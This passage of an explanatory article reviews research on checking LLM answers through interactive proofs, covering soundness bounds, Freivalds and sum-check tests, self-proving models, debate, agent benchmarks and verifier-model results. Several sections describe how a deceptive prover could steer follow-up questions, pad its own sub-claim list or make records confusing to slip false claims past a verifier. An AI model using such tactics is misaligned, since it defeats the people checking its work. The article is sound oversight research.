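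The proof goes round by round. A true claim always passes a check if the prover answers adequately and the verifier makes no mistake. The probability of both is at least a × c in the first round, and at least a × c in each later round if both happened in every earlier round. The probability that both happen in all K rounds is therefore at least (a × c)^K, and in that case the claim passes every check and the evidence value reaches the threshold. The real probability of reaching the threshold may be higher, since a true claim can also pass a check that the verifier carried out badly.

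The table shows both guarantees for checks with a q̄ of 0.5 and an a × c of 0.98.

| Passed checks | Evidence value | Chance that a false claim gets this far (at most) | Chance that a true claim gets this far (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

Requiring more checks gives better protection against false claims, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail. If a × c were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the guarantee for a true claim after five checks would be only 77%. (A larger round budget does no harm in itself, because the verifier stops as soon as the value reaches the threshold.)

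This differs from what the same three authors wrote four months earlier. In May 2026, Sedoc and colleagues wrote that both kinds of error shrink exponentially with the number of rounds, T. They gave the probability of accepting a true claim as at least 1 − p^T, where p is the probability that the verifier issues another challenge in a given round, and the probability of accepting a false claim as at most q^T. They relied on *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) for the conditions behind these guarantees. That short conference paper presented a conversation between a person and an LLM as an interactive proof. Zhang and colleagues now say that its guarantees assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds.

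Under the formula 1 − p^T, a true claim fails only if the verifier is still asking questions when the rounds run out. If the prover never gives a poor answer and the verifier never misjudges a good one, more rounds can only help. If either can make a mistake, the formula overstates the chance that a true claim passes.

The two formulas also seem to describe different verifiers. The first fits a verifier that may accept in any round, and the second fits one that accepts only after the claim has survived all T rounds. A verifier that may accept in the first round could accept a false claim with probability q, which is much higher than q^T. This doesn't change the test results in the May paper, which didn't rely on the guarantees.

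The claim about zero knowledge is also narrower now. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Zhang and Sedoc said that their protocol could be extended to have this property. The 2026 paper proves only that if a conversation is already zero-knowledge for a verifier that follows the rules, it remains so when the verifier stops at the threshold. In the schedule example this result is trivial, because an honest prover that always answers exactly has no information about the schedule that the organizer couldn't work out from the records.

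### The effective region

Besides δ, a user has to set a target for γ, the highest tolerable probability of failing to accept a true claim from an honest prover. The effective region is the set of review lengths at which the guarantees meet both targets. In the table above, if δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.10, only a review of five checks qualifies. Four checks let through too many false claims, and six might leave too many true ones unaccepted. If the user relaxes γ to 0.20, any length from five to eleven checks qualifies.

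When the numbers for each round don't depend on the length of the review, the region is an unbroken range of lengths. The limit on false acceptance sets the lower end, and the minimum for true acceptance sets the upper end. The region is empty if the shortest review that meets the limit on false acceptance already rejects too many true claims. Asking more questions can't fix that, though better checks or a more careful verifier might. A length outside the region may still work in practice, but the guarantees don't cover it.

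In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 0.20 and the verifier becomes slightly less reliable with each check, starting from a c of 0.985. With a δ of 0.10 and a γ of 0.20, the region runs from 2 to 11 checks. At two checks, a false claim passes with probability at most 4.5% and a true one with probability at least 96.9%. Few users would want to go from two checks to eleven, because that lowers a false claim's chance to at most about 1 in 20 million but also lowers the guarantee for a true claim to 80.1%.

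So far c has been a given number. For a person, it presumably depends on how hard the check is and how much effort they put into it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this formula:

c = f(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / r(expertise))

The load is the amount of material that the person has to read and keep in mind to carry out the check. The function f never exceeds 1, and it goes up or stays level as effort and expertise increase. The number r sets how much a given load hurts, and it is larger for experts, who can handle more material. (Expertise here includes access to tools.)

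If a person has a fixed amount of effort, a longer review leaves less for each check. A true claim is then more likely to be rejected, because it has more chances to fail and each check is less reliable. In the authors' example, a total effort of 20 units allows reviews of 2 to 4 checks, and 180 units allows 2 to 10. The minimum stays at 2 because two checks are already enough to keep out false claims. These results illustrate the formula, but the authors chose its shape and parameters rather than fitting them to data from people.

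### Five small checks or one large one

The formula is most useful for deciding whether to split a large check into smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues test this on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them takes many small multiplications and additions. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. (They use arithmetic in which every number wraps round at 101, so no entry gets large.)

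The verifier can do the whole multiplication again, which exposes any error if nothing goes wrong. Or it can use a shortcut that Freivalds published in 1977:

1. The verifier picks a list t of 20 random zeros and ones.
2. It asks the prover for B × t, for A times that result, and for C × t.
3. It recomputes all three with an exact calculator. The claim passes only if the replies are right and A × (B × t) equals C × t.

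If C is correct, the two results always agree. If C has a wrong entry in, say, its seventh column, switching the seventh number in t between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of those settings. A wrong matrix therefore passes at most half the time, which gives a q of 0.5.

Here are the guarantees for both methods with the same total effort, a δ of 0.05 and a γ of 0.10. (The true-acceptance figure for four checks and both figures for six are calculated from the paper's formulas.)

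| Review | False acceptance (at most) | True acceptance (at least) | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four Freivalds checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six Freivalds checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

The full multiplication has a q of 0, so it catches every wrong matrix if the verifier does it correctly. But under the effort formula, the probability of that is only 93.8%, and a wrong matrix might get through the rest of the time. A single check can't be more reliable than the person who does it. Each small check lets through up to half of the wrong matrices, but the probabilities multiply, so five checks let through at most about 3%.

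Splitting the check into five small ones gives a slightly weaker guarantee for a correct matrix than the full multiplication does. The verifier must also get each small check right about 98.9% of the time, while 95% would have been enough for the full multiplication.

Doing the full multiplication twice would not solve the problem. If the second attempt were as reliable as the first, false acceptance would fall to 0.4%, but the guarantee for a correct matrix would drop to 88%, below the target. Two multiplications would also take about 31,000 arithmetic operations, more than the limit of 20,000 that Zhang and colleagues set.

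By the odds rule from earlier, these guarantees mean that five passed checks multiply the odds that the matrix is correct by at least 0.911/0.033, or about 28. If 20% of the submitted matrices were correct, at least 87% of the accepted ones would be. In the four dialogue runs on GPQA Diamond that compared a standard verifier with a stricter one, acceptance by Haiku multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.6 to 5.0.

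The comparison between small and large checks is less solid than the mathematics of the Freivalds test. The five small checks need 11,700 operations, not far below the 15,600 for the full multiplication, and a calculator does the arithmetic either way. The small checks do better because Zhang and colleagues assume a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. At a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would also meet both targets, with guarantees of 3.4% and 96.6%. An expert who can handle the heavier load might gain nothing from splitting the check.

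The example also doesn't show that questioning the prover helps, because the verifier already has A, B and C and could run the Freivalds test without asking anything. As the authors acknowledge, their analysis doesn't show whether a dialogue is better than a written file with the same evidence.

### One conflict among 100 requirements

A passed challenge gives much weaker evidence for the schedule. With ten sessions there are 100 requirements, ten for the availability of speakers and rooms and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. A single conflict makes the claim false, but a random draw has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, q̄ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991. Each pass then raises the evidence value by less than 1%, and it takes 332 passes to reach 20.

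An organizer with time for 20 rounds would end with an evidence value of about 1.2 and would have to reject every schedule, good or bad. More time wouldn't help, because the guarantee for a good schedule is 0.9 multiplied by itself 332 times, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

Random sampling is a bigger problem here than carelessness. Even an organizer who never made a mistake would need 299 random draws for a 95% chance of finding a single conflict among the 100 requirements, while checking each requirement once would settle the question for certain. Random draws are wasteful because they can pick the same requirement repeatedly. Without repeats, 95 draws would be enough, but that is hardly less work than checking all 100.

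The matrix test works much better because each check depends on the whole matrix, so an error anywhere has at least an even chance of showing up. A conflict in the schedule shows up only when checking the one requirement it breaks. An argument in ordinary language is probably more like the schedule, since one step can be wrong while all the other steps are still correct.

The organizer's limit also depends on having a complete list that the prover can't influence. In the GPQA Diamond tests, the prover wrote its own list of three to five sub-claims. It could fill the list with true statements and leave out the step that fails. The chance that a question about a randomly chosen sub-claim would expose the mistake would then be unknown.

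### Mixing follow-up questions with random ones

People who review a schedule will want to follow up on replies that look odd, as well as ask random questions. But the prover's answers then influence what the verifier asks next, so a deceptive prover could steer the conversation towards the parts of the schedule that are fine.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by keeping some of the questions random. In each round, the verifier asks about a randomly drawn requirement with probability λ, which it sets before the round, and otherwise asks whatever it likes. The prover sees the question but can't tell how the verifier chose it. To be safe, the calculation assumes that the freely chosen questions never catch anything. If a random question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ when the verifier carries out the check correctly, then

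q̄ = 1 − c × λ × ρ

In the schedule example, suppose only a fifth of the questions are random. With c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.01, q̄ is 0.9982, and the organizer needs 1,663 passes instead of 332. About 333 of those will be random questions, roughly the same number as before. The other 1,330 add nothing to the guarantee, but they might well find a conflict sooner, and a failed check ends the review whether or not the question was random.

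This drawback is easier to accept when the random check is strong. If half of the questions in the matrix example were random Freivalds checks and c was 0.99, the verifier would need 11 passes instead of 5. But a true claim would also have to pass all 11, so with an a × c of 0.98, its guaranteed chance of doing so would fall from 90% to 80%.

### Where the numbers have to come from

The theorems convert q, c and a into guarantees but give no method for finding these numbers, so someone has to justify them for each new task. The value of q is the easiest to find, at least when the verifier can draw from a complete list or use a randomized test like Freivalds'. Zhang and colleagues mention other recent methods by Sadhuka and co-authors (2025) and Cho and Sun (2026) that use labelled or reference data to turn a model's scores into evidence. These methods are practical for more kinds of task,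 but their guarantees depend on how closely new cases resemble that data.

Justifying a value for c is harder because it has to hold at every point in the conversation and against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers but presents them in a hard-to-check way. An average is therefore not enough. For example, people might carry out a check correctly 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time when the records are confusing. A deceptive prover can make the records confusing, so the safe value of c is at most 0.70.

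The value of *a* depends on the model that answers the questions. The limit on false acceptance does not depend on *a*, so it holds even if the prover is dishonest. But without a justified value for *a*, nothing guarantees that the verifier will ever accept a true claim.

Even with good numbers, the guarantees apply to one review of one fixed claim. If the prover revises its answer, a new review begins, and the chances of a false acceptance add up across reviews, as they do with retries. The checks also can't show that the list of requirements matches what the user wanted, or that the records are correct.

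No study has measured a or c for people who review a model's answers in this way. An older experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite gives some reason for caution, since it shows that a small check isn't necessarily easy. Saunders and co-authors (2020) had each judge look at only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

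Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill part of this gap. Some participants would review a claim in a single pass, some would get a file of evidence divided into small pieces, and some would get the same pieces only by asking for them. Everyone would have the same total time. If those who asked for the pieces made fewer mistakes than those who were given the file, that would be evidence that the dialogue itself helps.

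## Challenges that carry a mathematical guarantee

A verifier that is a fixed program, like the Freivalds check on matrix products, doesn't get tired or misread a time. Apart from bugs in the code, its c is 1, and someone can prove a false-pass bound for it that holds for every prover. That leaves *a*, the probability that an honest prover gives an adequate reply. Researchers have trained a small model to give replies that pass, and have counted how often today's LLM agents manage it. Others have extended the proofs to tasks that depend partly on human judgment. (In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the verifier is itself a trained model, so it doesn't come with a bound of this kind.)

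### A model trained to prove its answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it usually gives an answer that it can also prove to a fixed verifier. Two guarantees of different kinds apply:

- **Soundness** belongs to the verifier and holds for every input and every prover. Here s stands for the limit on the probability that a wrong answer passes.
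- **Verifiability** belongs to the model and is an average. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn at random from a stated distribution.

The same paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, a title that refers to this difference. A trained network can't be expected to be right on every input, but the user doesn't need it to be if the verifier is sound, because a sound verifier almost always rejects any wrong answer. A model with verifiability β is also right at least β − s of the time.

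Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. If the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, it also sends 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, since anything that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. A wrong answer fails one of these checks whatever numbers the model sends, so s is 0.

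This test is the paper's only experiment. It has no challenge round, because the proof is a single message and the verifier asks no questions, although the paper's theory allows any number of rounds.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, which Amit and colleagues trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They used three training methods:

- **Transcript Learning** has the model imitate conversations that ended in acceptance. Someone must supply these conversations, for example by running an ordinary algorithm that finds the proofs.
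- **Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF)** has the model produce its own proofs for a copy of the verifier, and changes the model only after an acceptance. It needs no examples, but a model that never passes has nothing to learn from, so training has to start from one that sometimes does.
- **Annotated Transcript Learning** adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples. The model writes out these steps first, and only the final proof goes to the verifier.

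| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The RLVF run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while the training runs used to compare different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each.

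Finding the answer was much easier for the model than proving it. After plain Transcript Learning, every accepted answer was right, but so were about 97% of the rejected ones, so the selection gap was only 3 points. The gap was small only because the prover often couldn't prove answers it got right, which makes it a poor guide to trust here. With annotations, the gap rose to about 35 points even though the verifier was the same.

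Amit and colleagues calculated the highest score a model could get if it had only learned to copy the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute these proofs. Such a model would fail on every pair that needs more steps than the annotations showed. All of their annotated models scored above that limit.

The theory covers any task that has an interactive proof, but each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning works, with a number of examples that grows as the square of the length of the prover's messages. The proof assumes that the training objective has a single peak, which isn't true for real neural networks.

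Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train LLMs, has been described as an implementation of RLVF. A user gets the soundness guarantee only by running a sound verifier on each new answer, because training alone doesn't provide it.

### Claims that depend partly on human judgment

The divisor test works because arithmetic determines which answers are correct. Chen and colleagues study computations that also query an oracle, such as a human expert or a database. They aim for a verifier that needs far fewer oracle queries than the computation itself.

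Suppose a program asks, for each of 10,000 letters to a company, whether a person would call it a complaint. It then runs a long statistical analysis on the answers, and a model claims to know the result. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for this situation goes roughly as follows:

1. The prover writes down all 10,000 questions and answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After that it can't change the list without detection.
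2. The prover shows that the analysis gives the claimed result if the program uses the answers on the list. This part is pure computation, so an existing type of proof can handle it, and the verifier never has to read the whole list.
3. The verifier picks random entries, which the prover must reveal. The verifier puts those questions to a person and rejects if any answer differs.

The protocol relies on the computation being robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Say ε is 5%. If more than 5% of the list is wrong, then 59 random questions will expose an error with a probability of at least 95%. If 5% or less is wrong, the errors don't affect the result, so the claim is true anyway. The verifier would need the same 59 questions for a million letters. (This leaves out the very small chance that the cryptography fails.)

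In the general theorems, questions may depend on earlier answers. Let d be the number of levels of such dependence, and D the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation. These are the main results, leaving out logarithmic factors and the cost of a lower error rate:

| Assumption | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation is ε-robust | Any prover | About d/ε | About d × D |
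| The computation is ε-robust | Provers with realistic computing power | About 1/ε | A fixed number |
| A low-degree polynomial describes the oracle | Provers with realistic computing power | 1 | Very few |

"Realistic" here means that the prover's running time grows only as a polynomial, so it can't break the cryptography.

The method in the last row would be hard to use with people, although it looks remarkable. The verifier asks for the polynomial's value at one random point, which is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Chen and colleagues note that a standard construction turns any database into such a polynomial. But the random point will almost never be one of the original entries, so someone has to compute the value there, and a human expert can't do that because the point doesn't correspond to a real question.

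Chen and colleagues offer their protocols as an alternative to debate, in which two models defend opposite claims before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Unlike IP = PSPACE, their main theorem about debate still holds when the computation consults an oracle, because the second model can point to the one false answer on the list and the judge has to check only that one.

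Debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. A robust computation doesn't need an opponent to find the error, because either there are so many wrong answers that a random draw will probably hit one, or there are so few that they don't matter.

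This doesn't make debate unnecessary in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. The conference schedule had the same problem, since one conflict was enough to make the claim false.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples seems to have this problem too. An LLM writes a long legal contract, and a person has to be satisfied with every passage. One bad passage makes the whole contract bad, so the task isn't robust. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority answer of several people. That makes the human verdicts more dependable, but it doesn't make a spot check reliable. Suppose a contract has 200 passages and five people would judge each one, for 1,000 answers in total. Even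 if all five would call a certain passage bad, the prover only has to falsify three answers to reverse the majority. The verifier would need about 630 random questions, without repeats, for a 95% chance of hitting one of the three, while asking one person about every passage takes 200.

Robustness is more plausible when a result depends on an average over many judgments, as in the example with the letters. Even then, someone has to show that the particular analysis is robust before the guarantee applies. Chen and colleagues prove theorems and report no test with a language model.

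### How often LLM agents complete a proof

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current LLM agents can act as provers in protocols like these. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it write and run code. The paper's benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases. In 40 of them, the agent must complete an interactive proof with a program that asks random questions. The agent has ten minutes and one attempt.

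These 40 cases come from six problem families. One is the graph test described earlier, with 24 secret coin tosses instead of 20. In the others, the agent must prove the total of a very long sum, the output of a circuit, a lower bound on the number of different outputs a circuit can produce, the truth of a logical formula, or the existence of a closed route that visits every dot in a graph once. In every family, a false claim has a probability below 2^-23 (about 1 in 8.4 million) of passing.

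The sum protocol, called sum-check, shows how random questions can expose an error anywhere in a huge calculation. The prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. For the formula x + 2xy there are four combinations, with values 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. The protocol removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up the formula over both values of y and sends what is left, which is 4x. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4.
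2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. Since 4 × 7 = 28, the prover must now defend a smaller claim, that the total over y is 28 when x is 7.
3. The prover sends 7 + 14y. The verifier checks that 7 + 21 = 28, then picks a random number for y, say 5, which gives 77.
4. The verifier puts x = 7 and y = 5 into the original formula. It also gets 77, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. To pass the first check, it has to send something other than 4x, such as 5x. At x = 7 that gives 35 instead of 28, so the prover must now defend another false claim. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one choice of x would let the prover avoid detection. Otherwise the error remains until the last step, where the verifier computes the true value itself.

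The benchmark uses up to 400 variables, which give up to 2^400 combinations, too many to add up one by one. The verifier draws its random numbers from about 2.3 × 10^18 possibilities, and in any round at most five of them would let a false claim go undetected. Over 400 rounds, the chance of missing a false claim stays below 2^-50.

A single challenge round would give no guarantee here, because a prover with a false total can always pass the first check, as with 5x. The false-pass bound for that round alone is therefore 1, and the guarantee holds only once the whole chain is complete.

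The table shows how many interactive proofs each agent completed. It also shows how many each agent completed of the benchmark's 36 simpler cases, in which the agent sends one message and the verifier sends no challenges.

| Model | Interactive proofs (of 40) | One-message proofs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 16 |
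| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9 | 19 |
| GLM 5.3 | 9 | 17 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 16 |

Sol's 24 may owe a little to luck, since Sol averaged 21.0 over three runs (standard deviation 2.6). The software around the model also affects the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 12 interactive proofs with DeepSeek's own agent software and 7 with OpenAI's Codex.

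Every claim in the benchmark was true, so the scores measure only how well the agents can prove true claims. Nobody tried to get a false claim past the verifiers, and soundness rests on the mathematical proofs. The pass rates also depend on how Shu and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if Sol could finish it when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed without the solution.

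Even an accepted proof from the weakest agent, Kimi K3, is excellent evidence. Kimi K3 proved 3 of 40 true claims, or 7.5%. Dividing that by a false-pass rate of at most 1 in 8.4 million gives a factor of about 630,000. Haiku accepted right answers on GPQA Diamond far more often than Kimi K3 completed a proof, but its factor was at most 5 because it also accepted many wrong answers.

Rejection, however, is close to meaningless with such a weak prover, which failed on 37 true claims. Shu and colleagues propose giving the agent two sessions, one to prove the claim and one to prove its opposite, but they haven't yet used this method for any score. Because IP = PSPACE, any problem with an interactive proof also has one for the opposite claim. If the verifier accepts in exactly one session, the user has a reliable yes or no, even if nobody knew the answer in advance.

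Shu and colleagues also found that in 8 of Sol's 16 failures and 7 of Terra's 31, the agent had the right method but didn't complete the proof. In the rest, it never found an adequate method. They separately counted practical errors, such as malformed messages or losing track of the protocol, in 7 of Sol's failed runs and 18 of Terra's. An honest prover that knows how to prove a true claim can therefore still fail to prove it by mishandling the conversation.

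Better instructions helped with both problems. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score from 9 to 14. A general hint about the method left it at 9. Explaining how the particular case was built and giving a strategy for solving it raised the score to 22. This result is the least useful in practice, because a user who could give such an explanation might not need the agent.

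### When the formal claim is not the question

All these guarantees apply to a formal claim, and someone has to translate the original question into that claim. Suppose two machines are due for service today, then one every 212 days and the other every 159. A user asks when both will next be due on the same day. The right answer is in 636 days, the least common multiple of the two intervals. A model that mistakes this for a question about the greatest common divisor can answer 53 and prove, with a soundness error of zero, that 53 is the greatest common divisor.

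If a model proves a true formal claim that doesn't match the user's question, more challenge rounds can't catch the mistake. If a model picks the wrong formal claim 10% of the time, and wrong claims are as easy to prove as right ones, about 10% of the accepted answers will prove something the user didn't ask. The factor of 630,000 applies only to the formal claim.

Translating the protocol into code can also introduce errors. In Merlin-Bench, an AI agent wrote the task descriptions and the verifiers, and tested that the verifiers rejected some invalid proofs. People then reviewed the cases, but they focused more on the validation process and whether the cases made sense than on the details of the code. The 2^-23 bound applies to the protocol as written, and a bug in the code could let through false claims the protocol would reject.

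Many questions have no obvious formal version. The GPQA question about the retrovirus kit is an example, because no program defines the "best" way to design a test. Chen and colleagues' approach comes closest to handling such questions, because it can leave these judgments to an expert. However, someone must write the program that decides which judgments to ask for and how to combine them, and the proof takes that program as given.

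A verifier could challenge the translation by asking why the formal claim answers the user's question. This challenge is again in ordinary language and has no known false-pass bound, though it concerns one short statement instead of a long argument. For a narrow task like computing divisors, a person can check the translation once and reuse it for every pair of numbers, but varied exam questions would each need a separate check.

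## When the verifier cannot judge the answer

Most questions have no formal version, so the verifier has to judge the replies itself. A challenge then helps only if replies defending a wrong answer are less likely to satisfy the verifier than replies defending a right one.

Suppose a prover is asked how much two cubic centimetres of gold weigh, and it answers that gold weighs 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so two weigh 28.6 grams. A verifier that knows nothing about gold can find this mistake by asking how the prover got the total, because 2 × 19.3 is 38.6. If the prover instead writes 17.3 grams per cubic centimetre and a total of 34.6 grams, the arithmetic is correct but the density is wrong. When the verifier asks where the density comes from, the prover may say that it is the standard reference value. Only a verifier that knows the density, or can look it up, will notice the error.

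Sedoc and colleagues use this distinction between reasoning errors and confident factual errors to explain why their protocol worked better for some models and subjects than others. They didn't sort the wrong answers by type, so their results test the explanation only indirectly.

### Other pairs on GPQA Diamond

This table lists the pairs tested besides Sonnet with Haiku. The counts again come from the published percentages and refer to the prover's final answers.

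| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Precision | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 83 of 154 | 2 of 44 | 11.9 | 97.6% | +34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 109 of 187 | 3 of 11 | 2.1 | 97.3% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 75% | 144 of 184 | 4 of 14 | 2.7 | 97.3% | +17.3 |
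| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 (self-play) | 63% | 118 of 159 | 7 of 39 | 4.1 | 94.4% | +38.2 |

GPT-5.4-mini was the most selective verifier. Its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right from 3.5 to 41.5. But the test included only 44 wrong answers, so its true rate of accepting them could be from 1% to 15%. At 15%, acceptance would multiply the odds by only about 4, no better than Haiku in its best run. GPT-5.4-mini also withheld 71 right answers. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length before answering, eight samples agreed on 90% of the questions, and the agreed answer was right 97.2% of the time. Those samples come from a different test setup, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a user might gain more from letting the prover reason longer than from having a small model question it.

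The two Gemini rows have the same precision. This is weak evidence about either verifier, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95.45% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard without one.

Flash-Lite's main fault was withholding right answers. It failed to accept 86 of the 198 answers unchanged, and 78 of those were right. These counts don't fit well with Sedoc and colleagues' description of Flash-Lite as a verifier that any confident-sounding reply will satisfy.

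They attribute the larger gap with GPT-5.5-pro to sustained questioning, which averaged 14.3 rounds per question against 1.9 for Flash-Lite. But one dialogue could last at most 12 verifier turns, so the 14.3 must be a total over several attempts. With retries, Gemini had up to six attempts to convince GPT-5.5-pro, but only one to convince Flash-Lite. The two verifiers accepted about the same share of wrong answers (4 of 14 and 3 of 11). The gap grew mainly because GPT-5.5-pro withheld 40 right answers while Flash-Lite withheld 78, as one would expect if right answers get more chances to pass. A better verifier might have had the same effect, and these runs can't separate the two explanations. The improvement also took about 29 model calls per question instead of 4, or roughly 140 extra calls for each additional right answer accepted.

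### Results by subject

| Subject | Haiku (prover Sonnet) | GPT-5.4-mini (prover GPT-5.4) | Flash-Lite (prover Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, right accepted | 37 of 63 | 15 of 57 | 42 of 89 |
| Chemistry, wrong accepted | 9 of 30 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Physics, right accepted | 68 of 80 | 59 of 82 | 57 of 84 |
| Physics, wrong accepted | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Biology, right accepted | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 14 |
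| Biology, wrong accepted | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

(The Haiku column comes from the run with the challenge-first prompt.)

The best evidence that a weaker verifier can catch errors of reasoning comes from GPT-5.4-mini in chemistry. It accepted 15 answers and all were right, a gap of +46.2 points. Picking 15 of the 93 answers at random would yield only right answers about once in 3,500 tries. Sedoc and colleagues point out that chemistry questions often need long derivations, in which one wrong sign or ratio invalidates the argument. A verifier can notice such an error without knowing the answer.

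In physics, the same pair had a gap of only +9.9. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that physics errors are subtler and take more knowledge to expose. But GPT-5.4 gave four wrong answers in physics, too few to show that physics errors are harder to catch. Its verifier accepted one of the four, so the true acceptance rate could be anything from 5% to 70%.

The Haiku column is another reason for caution. If chemistry errors were easy to catch by following the argument, Haiku should have caught most of them too, but it accepted 9 of 30. Sonnet may have made a different kind of mistake from GPT-5.4, or Haiku may be worse at following derivations. All three wrong answers that Flash-Lite accepted were in biology, which fits the idea that missing facts are harder to detect, but there are only 19 biology questions.

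### Models that verify their own answers

Self-play wasn't obviously a weak form of verification in Sonnet's appendix run, even though a second copy of a model presumably holds the same false beliefs and so should be bad at catching at least factual errors. The interval for the gap was 26.0 to 50.4 points, and the ratio of 4.1 was between the ratios for the two appendix runs with Haiku as verifier (5.0 and 3.2).

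A much larger study found the opposite. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge their own and each other's solutions on nine benchmarks, including GPQA. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's overall accuracy. Gains were smallest when a model judged itself, somewhat larger when it judged other models of its family, and largest across families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models of their family.

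Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This might explain the better result for Sonnet, because Sedoc and colleagues ran it without extended thinking. By Lu and colleagues' measure, Sonnet gained 14 points when it verified its own answers and 19 points when Haiku verified them in the standard appendix run, but each figure comes from a single run.

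The study's verifiers read a solution and gave a verdict without asking questions, so the study doesn't test challenge rounds. Its results still support the distinction between reasoning and knowledge, because mathematical and logical tasks consistently showed larger gains than the others.

### Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam, the harder of the two test sets, a stronger pair did much better than Sonnet and Haiku. Here is the odds rule for both pairs, using the prover's first answers to the 513 questions:

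| | Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 110 of 298 (36.9%) |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 1.99 |
| Odds before the verdict | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Odds after acceptance | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Precision | 15.2% | 59.0% |
| Selection gap (95% interval) | −7.1 (−13.9 to +0.1) | +27.9 (+19.6 to +36.3) |

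For Haiku, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.54 to 1.13, so its acceptance is unlikely to have been useful.

Gemini's acceptance doubled the odds that an answer was right, but 41% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, Gemini would have had to accept right answers at 12.5 times the rate at which it accepted wrong ones.

Gemini also accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong answers than Haiku did, but it did better because it accepted nearly three times the share of right ones. This compares pairs, though, and GPT-5.5's mistakes may have been harder to spot than Sonnet's.

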